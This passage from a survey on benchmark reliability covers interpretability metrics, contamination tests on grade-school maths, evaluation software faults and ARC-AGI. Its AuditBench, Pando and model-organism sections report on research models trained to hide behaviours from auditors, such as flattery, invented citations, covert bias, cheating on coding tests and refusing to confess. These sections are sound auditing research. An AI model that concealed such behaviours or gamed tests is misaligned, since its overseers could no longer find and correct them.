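Two of the metrics remove features and measure the effect on a classifier. In spurious correlation removal (SCR), a classifier has learned to recognise professions partly by gender, and removing the features tied to gender should make it rely on profession alone. In targeted probe perturbation (TPP), removing the features for one profession should hurt the classifier for that profession and no other. The last two metrics test how well an SAE can make a model forget a subject, and whether a general feature fails to activate in cases where a more specific one activates instead.

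Karvonen and colleagues write that simpler baselines beat SAEs on several of these tasks, but they kept the tasks for coverage. More worryingly, an SAE may score well without having learned anything about the model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. In many settings, the automated interpretability and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained networks.

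*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. In its most successful baseline, each feature started as a random direction and could move only slightly during training. This baseline scored close to ordinary SAEs on automated interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

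The features could change more than "slightly" suggests. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting direction, which allows an angle of about 37 degrees. A feature at that limit is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a direction chosen by training, so training can still change it considerably. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the SAE explained 58% of the variation in the hidden vectors instead of 85%, and RAVEL scores fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Only the sparse probing scores barely changed, and at one setting the frozen and trained versions both scored 0.70. Some of the 73,728 features will match a concept by luck, so a random baseline is most necessary for sparse probing with a single feature.

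David Chanin, one of SAEBench's creators, later tested its metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026). He first scored one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds. Most scores barely changed, but the standard deviation of TPP with 50 features removed was 23% of its average. With 500 features removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training went on, which would mean that training makes an SAE worse. He then trained four similar SAEs three times each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished them, and four of those just measured reconstruction.

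Chanin recommends abandoning TPP and SCR. The most reliable metric was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five and was added to SAEBench after publication. The correction came from inside the project, as it did at RobustBench, but a researcher who had already chosen an SAE design by its TPP score may have based that choice on noise.

### Planting features and circuits

A random baseline can show that a metric is too generous but not what the right answer is, so researchers who want known answers to check against have to plant them in the data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) do this in *SynthSAEBench*, generating artificial hidden vectors from a known list of features, some of which occur together or form hierarchies, as concepts in language do. They describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE design that fails when the data fit its assumptions perfectly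 is unlikely to work on a real model.

Chanin used these data to test SAEBench's metrics. He built a perfect SAE out of the true features, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on one of the metrics, SCR, at its usual setting. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 3,200 planted features. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were ones that occurred often.

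*InterpBench* (2024) does the same for circuits. It contains 86 small transformers, each trained to carry out a known algorithm in known components, so researchers can check the circuit a method finds against the true one. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, did substantially better than a method that learns which parts to switch off. ACDC was statistically indistinguishable from EAP-IG, which did best among MIB's baselines.

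### AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

A planted answer can also be a behaviour. In alignment auditing, an investigator searches a model for hidden or unwanted tendencies, and usually nobody knows whether the investigator has missed one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with known hidden behaviours. The 14 behaviours include constant flattery, invented citations about AI safety, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation that appears only when a user discusses specific legislation.

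Each behaviour appears in four models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one model in each pair was trained more strongly not to admit it. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training because an auditing tool might work only on behaviours trained in a particular way. They also released smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B.

Human investigators are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so the benchmark uses an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent questions a model until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or word fragments), then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if a second language model judges any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set.

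The baseline agent, which had only ordinary chat, found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all work from outside the model. One has the model continue raw text instead of a conversation (58.0%), one has it write the user's next message (53.2%), and one writes the opening words of its answer (51.6%). All three used a helper model to produce many varied prompts, and without it they did no better than ordinary chat. Part of the gain may come from the agent seeing more of the model's output, because the 25,000-token limit does not count what the tools return.

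Tools that read or alter the model's internals did worse. On models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools averaged 46.9% success, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the averages were 34.4% and 33.5%. On models with the stronger training, the internal tools lowered success by three to four points. Steering a model toward honesty was harmful overall (22.3%), because the model often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

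The agent's weaknesses explain part of this. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without the helper, the agent never used the tool. When it audited a model that cheats on impossible programming problems, SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. AuditBench therefore measures a tool and an agent together, and the ranking of tools could change with a more capable agent.

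### Pando: do internal tools add anything?

A tool that helps an investigator discover a model's rule adds nothing if the model would have explained the rule when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controls for this. Each of its 720 models, all based on the small Gemma 2 2B, makes yes-or-no decisions about descriptions with ten fields, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other details. The decisions follow a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models learned to explain their rule accurately, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation.

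An AI agent sees ten cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and has to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a tool can help. Let D be the ten decided cases, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

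Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already reveal. If the explanation gives the rule away, this quantity is close to zero and no tool can help much.

The table shows the percentage of new cases predicted correctly.

| Information or method | No explanation | Accurate explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
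| Ten cases only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote over possible trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

When the model explained itself accurately, reading the explanation was the best strategy. Otherwise, only gradient-based tools reliably helped. Gradients measure how much a small change in each field would alter the decision. The best of these tools, a refined version called relevance patching, gained 4.7 points when there was no explanation and 3.7 when the explanation was false. SAE features, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate state into words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the logit lens mostly reflected which field it was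 applied to, whereas gradients reflected whether the field mattered to the decision.

The last row of the table shows the results of a simple program that lists decision trees consistent with the ten cases and takes a majority vote, without access to the model's internals. Relevance patching beat it by 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points. The program has an unfair advantage, since it considers only trees and the rule is a tree, but these small margins show how little the internals have added so far, even in a very simple setting.

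Prediction accuracy also understates what the gradient tools find. In the no-explanation setting, relevance patching raised the agent's score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but the agent still had trouble finding the exact thresholds. The hardest models, those with four fields, are of little use for comparing tools. Every method scored between 57% and 61% on them, while always giving the more common answer would score between 50% and 60%.

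### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

Training a model only to add one behaviour may leave traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not. Sheshadri and colleagues list this among AuditBench's limitations, and their results contain a likely example. Text completion with the helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned from documents, and was much less effective on the others. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when it continues raw text, but a model that acquired a bad behaviour by accident would have no such documents in its training.

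In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the way a quirk is planted affects how easily tools can find it. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, then tried four tools that examine a model's internals. The tools' success still varied greatly with the training method. Leaving aside models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's answers, success was often lowest when the quirk had been mixed into a stage of the developer's original training instead of added afterwards. It was usually much lower still in the models that had learned by imitation. Mixing the quirk into the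 original training is probably closer to how real models acquire unwanted behaviour, so scores on standard planted models may be too optimistic. But all the models had only about a billion parameters, and no training method consistently made quirks the easiest to find.

Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, checked 80 of Pando's models and found that training had reduced their chat quality to 86% of the original model's and made their reasoning look unnatural. After the models were retrained with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that had regained the most general ability. It also worked better on the Lottery models that had stayed closest to the original.

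This complicates the usual defence of planted answers, that a tool which fails on an easy case will also fail on a hard one. The logit lens may have done poorly in Pando partly because the models were damaged. The other tools may or may not be affected, so Pando's results for them are more reliable but not conclusive.

A planted behaviour may also be too weak to serve as an answer. If a model trained to flatter rarely does so, an investigator who reports no hidden flattery has not made a mistake. In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reported a test of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its documented behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen 3 14B. Only seven passed. The 13 models seem to be the smaller Qwen versions,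 so the result does not invalidate the main experiments on Llama, but anyone who uses the Qwen models should run a similar check first.

### Tuning to a published answer key

AuditBench's 14 behaviours are public, and the agent gets ten guesses. An agent with the list could name ten behaviours at random and be right 71% of the time (10/14) without examining the model, compared with 58% for the best tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already in use when the list appeared, so the original results are probably safe, but the list may be in the training data of later language models. There seems to be no published case of this yet. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes tests on other models in which AuditBench's investigator had a less complete hint. It was told in advance that it was looking for a biased preference, but not what the preference was for.

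Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of the 56 models for developing their tools, which is good practice, but their published results include those models. Their main example of SAEs helping comes from one of the 12, a model that secretly opposes AI regulation. SAE features raised the agent's success on it from one run in 16 to eight in 16. Tuning on the development models can't explain all the results, however, because text completion did almost as well on document-trained models with the stronger training against confession, none of which was in the development set.

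Pando provides the most direct evidence on how much tuning matters. Zhong and colleagues had an AI coding agent try 78 ways of improving a Pando investigator over about 25 hours, using only the car-buying models without explanations. The best version beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on those models and by 1.4 points on other kinds of decision. Most of the gain therefore carried over, though both differences are within the margin of error. However, the other decisions follow the same kind of hidden tree, and a whole field would make far more than 78 attempts over several years.

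Testing researchers on new models would be a better safeguard than asking them not to look at the answers. Sheshadri and colleagues released the software that generates their models, so an organiser could generate a new set, publish it without describing the models' behaviours, and score researchers' guesses.

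## Rewritten grade-school problems: GSM8K, GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic

An organiser has to train new models to make a fresh interpretability test, but only has to write new problems to make one for school arithmetic. Researchers have written new problems several times to find out whether language models had overfitted GSM8K, the best-known school arithmetic test.

OpenAI released GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) in 2021. It has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, which need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In a typical one, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (624). By April 2024, the best models' reported scores were above 95%.

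GSM8K is now too easy to separate leading models. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, solved nearly all the problems in Kutakh's tests. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Of the 52 benchmarks they studied that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, at least one company's models had reached 80% on 27, and 15 of the other 25 had only appeared in 2025. The GSM8K results from 2024 are therefore out of date, but the methods still apply to newer benchmarks.

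### GSM1k: new problems of matched difficulty

In 2024 the data company Scale AI built GSM1k, a new set of problems modeled on GSM8K, much as Recht and colleagues had built new test sets for ImageNet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, for which human workers were paid about $180,000. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve and wrote a new one that took that many. Scale AI banned the use of chatbots. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the company discarded the problem if the two answers differed.

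Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those also passed a general quality audit. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team dropped more of them until the two distributions matched. That left 1,250 problems, or 1,205 in the paper's final version.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the new problems match GSM8K. They showed crowd workers four GSM8K problems and one new one, and the workers picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Other workers solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes. Two old language models whose training data predate GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because neither solved more than 6% of the problems.

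GSM1k was semi-private because Scale AI also tested commercial models on it. The team held back a few extra problems in case of a leak. In the first version of the paper, they promised to publish everything by the end of 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Few benchmark developers set the terms for retiring a benchmark in advance.

The table shows some results from the first version, in percent. The last column shows results from repeating the test with a prompt whose worked examples do not come from GSM8K. A negative number means the model did better on the new problems.

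| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Points lost | Points lost, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 74.5 | 61.1 | 13.5 | 13.8 |
| Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct | 85.9 | 76.0 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 78.2 | 68.4 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 0.7 | −1.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 78.5 | 78.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 | 91.0 | 91.8 | −0.7 | 1.4 |

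For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the difference between its GSM8K and GSM1k scores has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Losses below three points may therefore be due to chance, but losses of eight or more are not. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on GSM1k.

The size of the loss depended heavily on the test set-up. Changing the prompt more than halved the loss for Phi-3-mini and Mixtral. In the final version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues also raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,000 tokens, because the old limit had cut off some answers, and an unfinished answer is usually marked wrong. The largest loss in that version is 8 points, down from 13 in the original, but the paper still concludes that some model families had overfitted.

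### Why the strongest models lost little

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The strongest models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have kept test items out of the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a loss, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

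Ability can't fully explain these drops, however. In the first version's main test, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct solved almost the same share of the new problems (75.3% and 76.0%), but Mixtral's score was 9.9 points lower than on GSM8K, while GPT-3.5's was 0.7 points lower. Something other than ability must therefore have raised Mixtral's GSM8K score, either in its training or in the way the test handled its answers.

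Memorised test items explain only part of such gaps. Models usually assign a higher probability to text they saw in training, so Zhang and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K test problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the problems an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data about correct solution steps, which may have taught it GSM8K's reasoning without its wording. The Llemma models had almost no gap, although their public training data included a few GSM8K items. Developers may also have used GSM8K scores to choose between versions of a model, which would be adaptive overfitting without any contamination.

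Even the overfitted models could do arithmetic. Phi-3-mini solved 68% of problems it can't have seen, about as many as a model roughly 35 times its size.

### GSM-Symbolic: one problem in many versions

*GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024), gets new items with less work by turning 100 GSM8K test problems into templates in which a program can replace the names and numbers. Each template has rules that keep the answer sensible, for example that a total must divide evenly among the people sharing it. The team generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 test sets of 100 problems, and ran 25 models on them. They also added or removed clauses, and built a separate set with irrelevant clauses.

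The table follows a problem about the cost of a 60-minute phone call. The last two rows illustrate the method and do not come from the paper.

| Version | Price of the call | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | $0.60 a minute throughout | $36 |
| Standard | $0.60 a minute for 10 minutes, then $0.50 | 6 + 25 = $31 |
| One clause more | As above, but $0.30 after 25 minutes | 6 + 7.50 + 10.50 = $24 |
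| Two clauses more | As above, with 25% off bills over $10 | 0.75 × 24 = $18 |
| New numbers | $0.80 for 15 minutes, then $0.40, for a 45-minute call | 12 + 12 = $24 |
| Irrelevant clause | Standard, plus "five minutes of the call were about the weather" | $31 |

Of the 25 models, 21 were more accurate on the original problems than on the new versions, on average. Changing only the names had a small effect, and changing the numbers had a larger one. Accuracy also fell as the number of clauses rose, but this alone is weak evidence about how a model reasons, since longer problems are harder for people too.

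The irrelevant clauses reduced accuracy by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65 points on such problems. Putting eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt helped some models that were weaker on GSM8K, but not the main models tested. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

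### Statistical objections

Mirzadeh and colleagues treat the spread between the 50 test sets as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce one that large. Gemma2-9B's best set was more than 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the difference was about 15 points. If a model has an 85% chance of solving each problem, its score on a set of 100 problems has a standard error of 3.6 points, and the best of 50 sets will on average be about 16 points above the worst. A pupil who had mastered the method would solve every version, but the model's average score already shows that it has not mastered them all.

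The drop from the old problems to the new ones is also uncertain, because there are only 100 old problems and every model answered the same ones. If the old problems happen to be slightly easier than their variants, almost every model's score will drop, so the results from the 21 models are not independent evidence.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models, all with downloadable weights, and took this into account. For each model they fitted

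log(p / (1 − p)) = a_q + bV,

where p is the chance of a right answer, a_q is the easiness of template q, and V is 1 for a new version and 0 for the original. A negative b means that the new versions are harder for the model. To see how uncertain b was, they refitted the equation 2,000 times on random samples of the templates. It differed significantly from zero in only eight of the 20 models.

The other 12 models were not necessarily robust, because a real drop of three or four points can easily go unnoticed with only 100 original problems. Chance alone would usually produce fewer than eight significant results out of 20 at the 5% level.

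Although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the new numbers in the same range as GSM8K's, Długosz and colleagues found that they were larger on average. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers written as digits in a problem. For the kiwi problem, that is log 44 + log 58, or about 3.4, and writing 440 and 580 instead would raise it to 5.4. When they added this measure to the equation, about half of the remaining significant drops disappeared. Harder arithmetic therefore probably explains part of the apparent failure of reasoning.

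They also gave the eight models four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a written calculation. For five models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four. Phi-2 still did worse on the new versions when it wrote out its reasoning but not when it wrote programs, which suggests it struggled with the calculations themselves. Phi-3.5-mini showed the opposite pattern, though its result only just reached significance. These differences make a single explanation for all the models unlikely.

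None of this applies to the irrelevant clauses, which Długosz and colleagues did not test and whose effect is too large to be chance. It is less clear how to interpret that effect, because someone who reads that five kiwis were small may reasonably wonder why the problem mentions it, and Mirzadeh and colleagues' main results include no human scores for comparison.

There is also evidence against their broader claim that models only match patterns. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models without giving examples, and chose rules that conflict with ordinary word patterns. For each rule they report on, at least one model clearly followed it. The models included GPT-4o, which had also lost very little accuracy on GSM-Symbolic. These are early results on a few rules, but it is hard to see how imitating familiar text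 could produce them.

### A graduate economics exam in 2026

Irrelevant information still misleads models newer than those of 2024. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems and made a second version of each by adding an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long. Thirty-eight models answered both versions, with and without a request to explain the answer, five times each.

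The models solved 58.7% of the clean problems on average. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 18 points. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, by up to 27.3 points, and the other, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but did not reduce the drop caused by the passage. The models also tended to rate problems as easier when they included the passage.

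Models that reason at length before answering lost about as much as models that cannot, although longer reasoning might have been expected to help a model ignore the passage. The models ran on default settings, so the result does not show how they would do with maximum reasoning effort.

The design avoids several weaknesses of GSM-Symbolic. Each problem is its own control, the numbers stay the same, and the margin of error allows for differences between problems as well as between models. But it has no version with 37 harmless words, so it can't separate the effect of a misleading passage from that of a longer question. Akimitsu also decided which passages were irrelevant, which is harder to judge in graduate economics than in a grade-school problem about kiwis. The problems are private to keep them out of training data, so researchers who want to check them have to ask for access.

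### Generating problems on demand

A generator can produce a whole class of problems, rather than the thousands of versions of one problem that a template can produce. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) has generators for 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. A program checks each new problem and finds either its single solution or all of its solutions, so no one has to write the answer key. Among the 101 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56% on the ten hardest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27%.

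A randomly generated problem is unlikely to have been memorised if the task has far more possible problems than the training data contain. For example, if a task has 10¹⁵ possible problems and the training data contain 10¹² of them, the chance that a random new problem is among them is at most 10¹² / 10¹⁵, or one in a thousand.

This argument is weaker for some of the tasks. Srivastava and colleagues say only that one logic task has more than 10¹² possible problems, which is no more than the assumed size of the training data. Another task asks the model to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that none attacks another. With boards from 4 to 12 squares wide and no further conditions, there are only nine problems, and their solutions are widely available online. Some of the variety in the Tower of Hanoi task comes from relabelling the pegs, which changes the text without changing the puzzle.

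Generating new test problems does not stop developers from training a model on problems from the same generator. BeyondBench is a public software package, and the GSM-Symbolic templates are public too, so a developer can produce millions of practice problems with answers. Training on them would be task contamination, as Nwadike and colleagues define it. Srivastava and colleagues accept this, and regard learning a general method from similar problems as a real ability that the benchmark should measure. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a model can solve Sudoku, but it is a poor basis for conclusions about reasoning in general, because a high score may reflect a few dozen well-practiced procedures. Keeping some of the generators private would help.

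BeyondBench also adjusts the size of its problems to each model's output limit. A Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs need 255 moves and ten need 1,023. Models with an output limit of 32,000 tokens get at most eight discs, and models with longer limits could get ten. This avoids marking a model wrong because it reached its output limit, but the benchmark may then test two models on different problems.

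### When the test produces the finding

Researchers who alter test items need software to make the changes, run the models and read the answers, and faults in that software can be mistaken for facts about a model. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, July 2026) lists five classes of such faults that the researchers ran into in their own work. They were checking five safety benchmarks with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, by making some edits that should change the answer and others that should not.

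An edit may never reach the model, a failure called a silent no-op. In one case, a program relabelled the answer options, but the code that built the final prompt didn't use the new labels. On two benchmarks, every "relabelled" question was identical to the original, so the models would have seemed perfectly robust to relabelling.

The program that reads the answers may also fail. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it could read only 44% of Qwen's answers and counted the rest as wrong. Edits that changed the style of the answers also changed how many the program could read, which looked like a change in the model's accuracy.

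Unfaithful scoring means the program does not follow the benchmark's own rules. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly. The program treated the stereotyped sentence as the right answer, so Mistral's 99% looked like excellent fairness when it meant the opposite. Li and colleagues introduced another scoring error while repairing the silent no-op. On ToxiGen, a test of hate speech detection, the new program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next tokens. It usually found neither and fell back on a default answer, so rewording the questions appeared to have no effect.

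Broken pairing is a statistical error. An analysis that resamples the original and altered questions separately ignores which ones belong together, so it misstates the uncertainty. The last class, a mismatch between the measure and the benchmark, is an error of interpretation. BBQ tests for social bias, and a fair model should give the same answer when a question swaps one group for another. Qwen's answers did not change, but it scored 34% on questions with three options, so it may have been guessing rather than treating the groups fairly.

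Li and colleagues recommend that researchers publish a log of every fault they find, with the wrong and corrected numbers. They do not claim that their list is complete, and a study of two models can't show how common these faults are. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, suggests that the concern extends beyond safety tests. It checked for 15 kinds of failure and recorded the presence of each one separately from its effect on the score, because the effect sometimes couldn't be measured.

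With the standard prompt, DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL solved 18.5% of GSM8K and 20.7% of the new problems in GSM1k, so it seemed not to have overfitted. With the other prompt, it solved 75.4% of GSM8K and 64.6% of GSM1k, a loss of 10.8 points. The standard scoring marked correct answers as wrong if they were in an unexpected format. This probably explains the low scores, and it would have hidden one of the largest losses in the study.

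### What a drop can show

Once the software is sound, a lower score on rewritten problems still has at least four possible causes, and each leaves different traces.

If a model has overfitted, its accuracy should drop more from GSM8K to GSM1k than that of models that do equally well on GSM1k. A single model's drop would not be informative without this comparison. GSM1k covers dozens of models, so the gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is informative.

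If the new problems are harder, people and models with no exposure to the old test should do worse on them too. GSM1k's timed human trial found no such effect. A similar check could have caught the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic's problems before publication.

Faulty labels lower every model's score. Templates make the problem worse because a mistake in one template affects all 50 of its versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues read ten versions of each template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. That catches most gross errors, but not a wrong label that two weak models happen to match.

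A model's failure on an altered problem points to fragile reasoning only if the model solved the original, the altered version is no harder, and its reference answer is correct. Showing this requires matched pairs and repeated runs, as in the economics exam, because a model that is right 85% of the time will fail some rewritten problems however they are worded.

The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because a capable model may have trained on every GSM8K answer and still solve new problems equally well. GPT-4's result shows that its GSM8K score fairly measured its ability, but its training data may still have included GSM8K problems.

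## ARC-AGI: hidden tasks and a new version about once a year

GSM8K's problems were public from the start, so researchers could check for overfitting only afterwards, by writing new ones. ARC-AGI is a series of abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its makers try to prevent overfitting by hiding the tasks used for scoring and, since 2025, by releasing a new version about once a year.

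The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how much it already knows. In April 2024 he and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that develops the benchmark, tests commercial models on it and holds a yearly contest on Kaggle.

### Grid puzzles and video games

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) have the same format. Each task has a few worked examples, typically three, and at least one test input, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Each example is a pair of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. In a simple invented case, every input contains several blue shapes, and every output is the same grid with the largest shape turned red. The test taker gets a new input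 and two attempts to produce the exact output.

Every task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks should not help. The rules use only ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting and basic geometry. ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several rules or apply them in sequence. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task.

ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games, described in the foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover by trial what the keys do, what is dangerous and what counts as winning, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

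The score depends on how many actions the player uses. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model earns

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels have more weight, and the final score is the average over all games. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as the baseline scores only 25%. If every game had five levels, a model that finished the first three at the baseline pace and then got stuck would score 40%. An ARC-AGI-3 score is therefore not the percentage of games that a model can solve.

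### What "100% solvable by humans" means

Two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 test. They scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public and kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved.

For the more elaborate ARC-AGI-3 study, the foundation paid people in San Francisco $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each candidate game, with one attempt each, and the foundation again kept only games that at least two had finished. The launch paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

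The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Its selection rule guarantees this, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. In the published results for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end. Only two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%.

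The human baseline is also stricter than it sounds. At launch it was the second-best player's result on each level. Three weeks later ARC Prize changed it to the median player's result, because one lucky run could set an unfair standard. The median includes only people who completed the level, so a model that scores 100% has done much better than the average tester.

### How quickly scores rose

ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest. The winner of a 2020 Kaggle contest solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The 2024 winner reached 53.5% with a model that kept training on each task's examples during the test. Models that reason at length before answering then closed most of the gap. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

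The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2025 scored 24%. Eight months later, Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%. The foundation announced its 2026 contest results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks with open-source systems that run offline. The winner scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster still. Before launch, contestants built specialised agents for a preview of three hidden games, and the best scored 12.58%. At launch, none of the four general-purpose models tested scored above 0.5%. In the table, the standard harness is the foundation's own software, and the provider's harness uses features that the developer designed for its model.

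| Tested in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Around June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The November figures come from Faisal, who puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on the standard harness.

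### Who sees which tasks

ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. Anyone can play the public games or train a model on them. The foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private games. It ranks contest entries on the private games, which it shares only with a few trusted partners.

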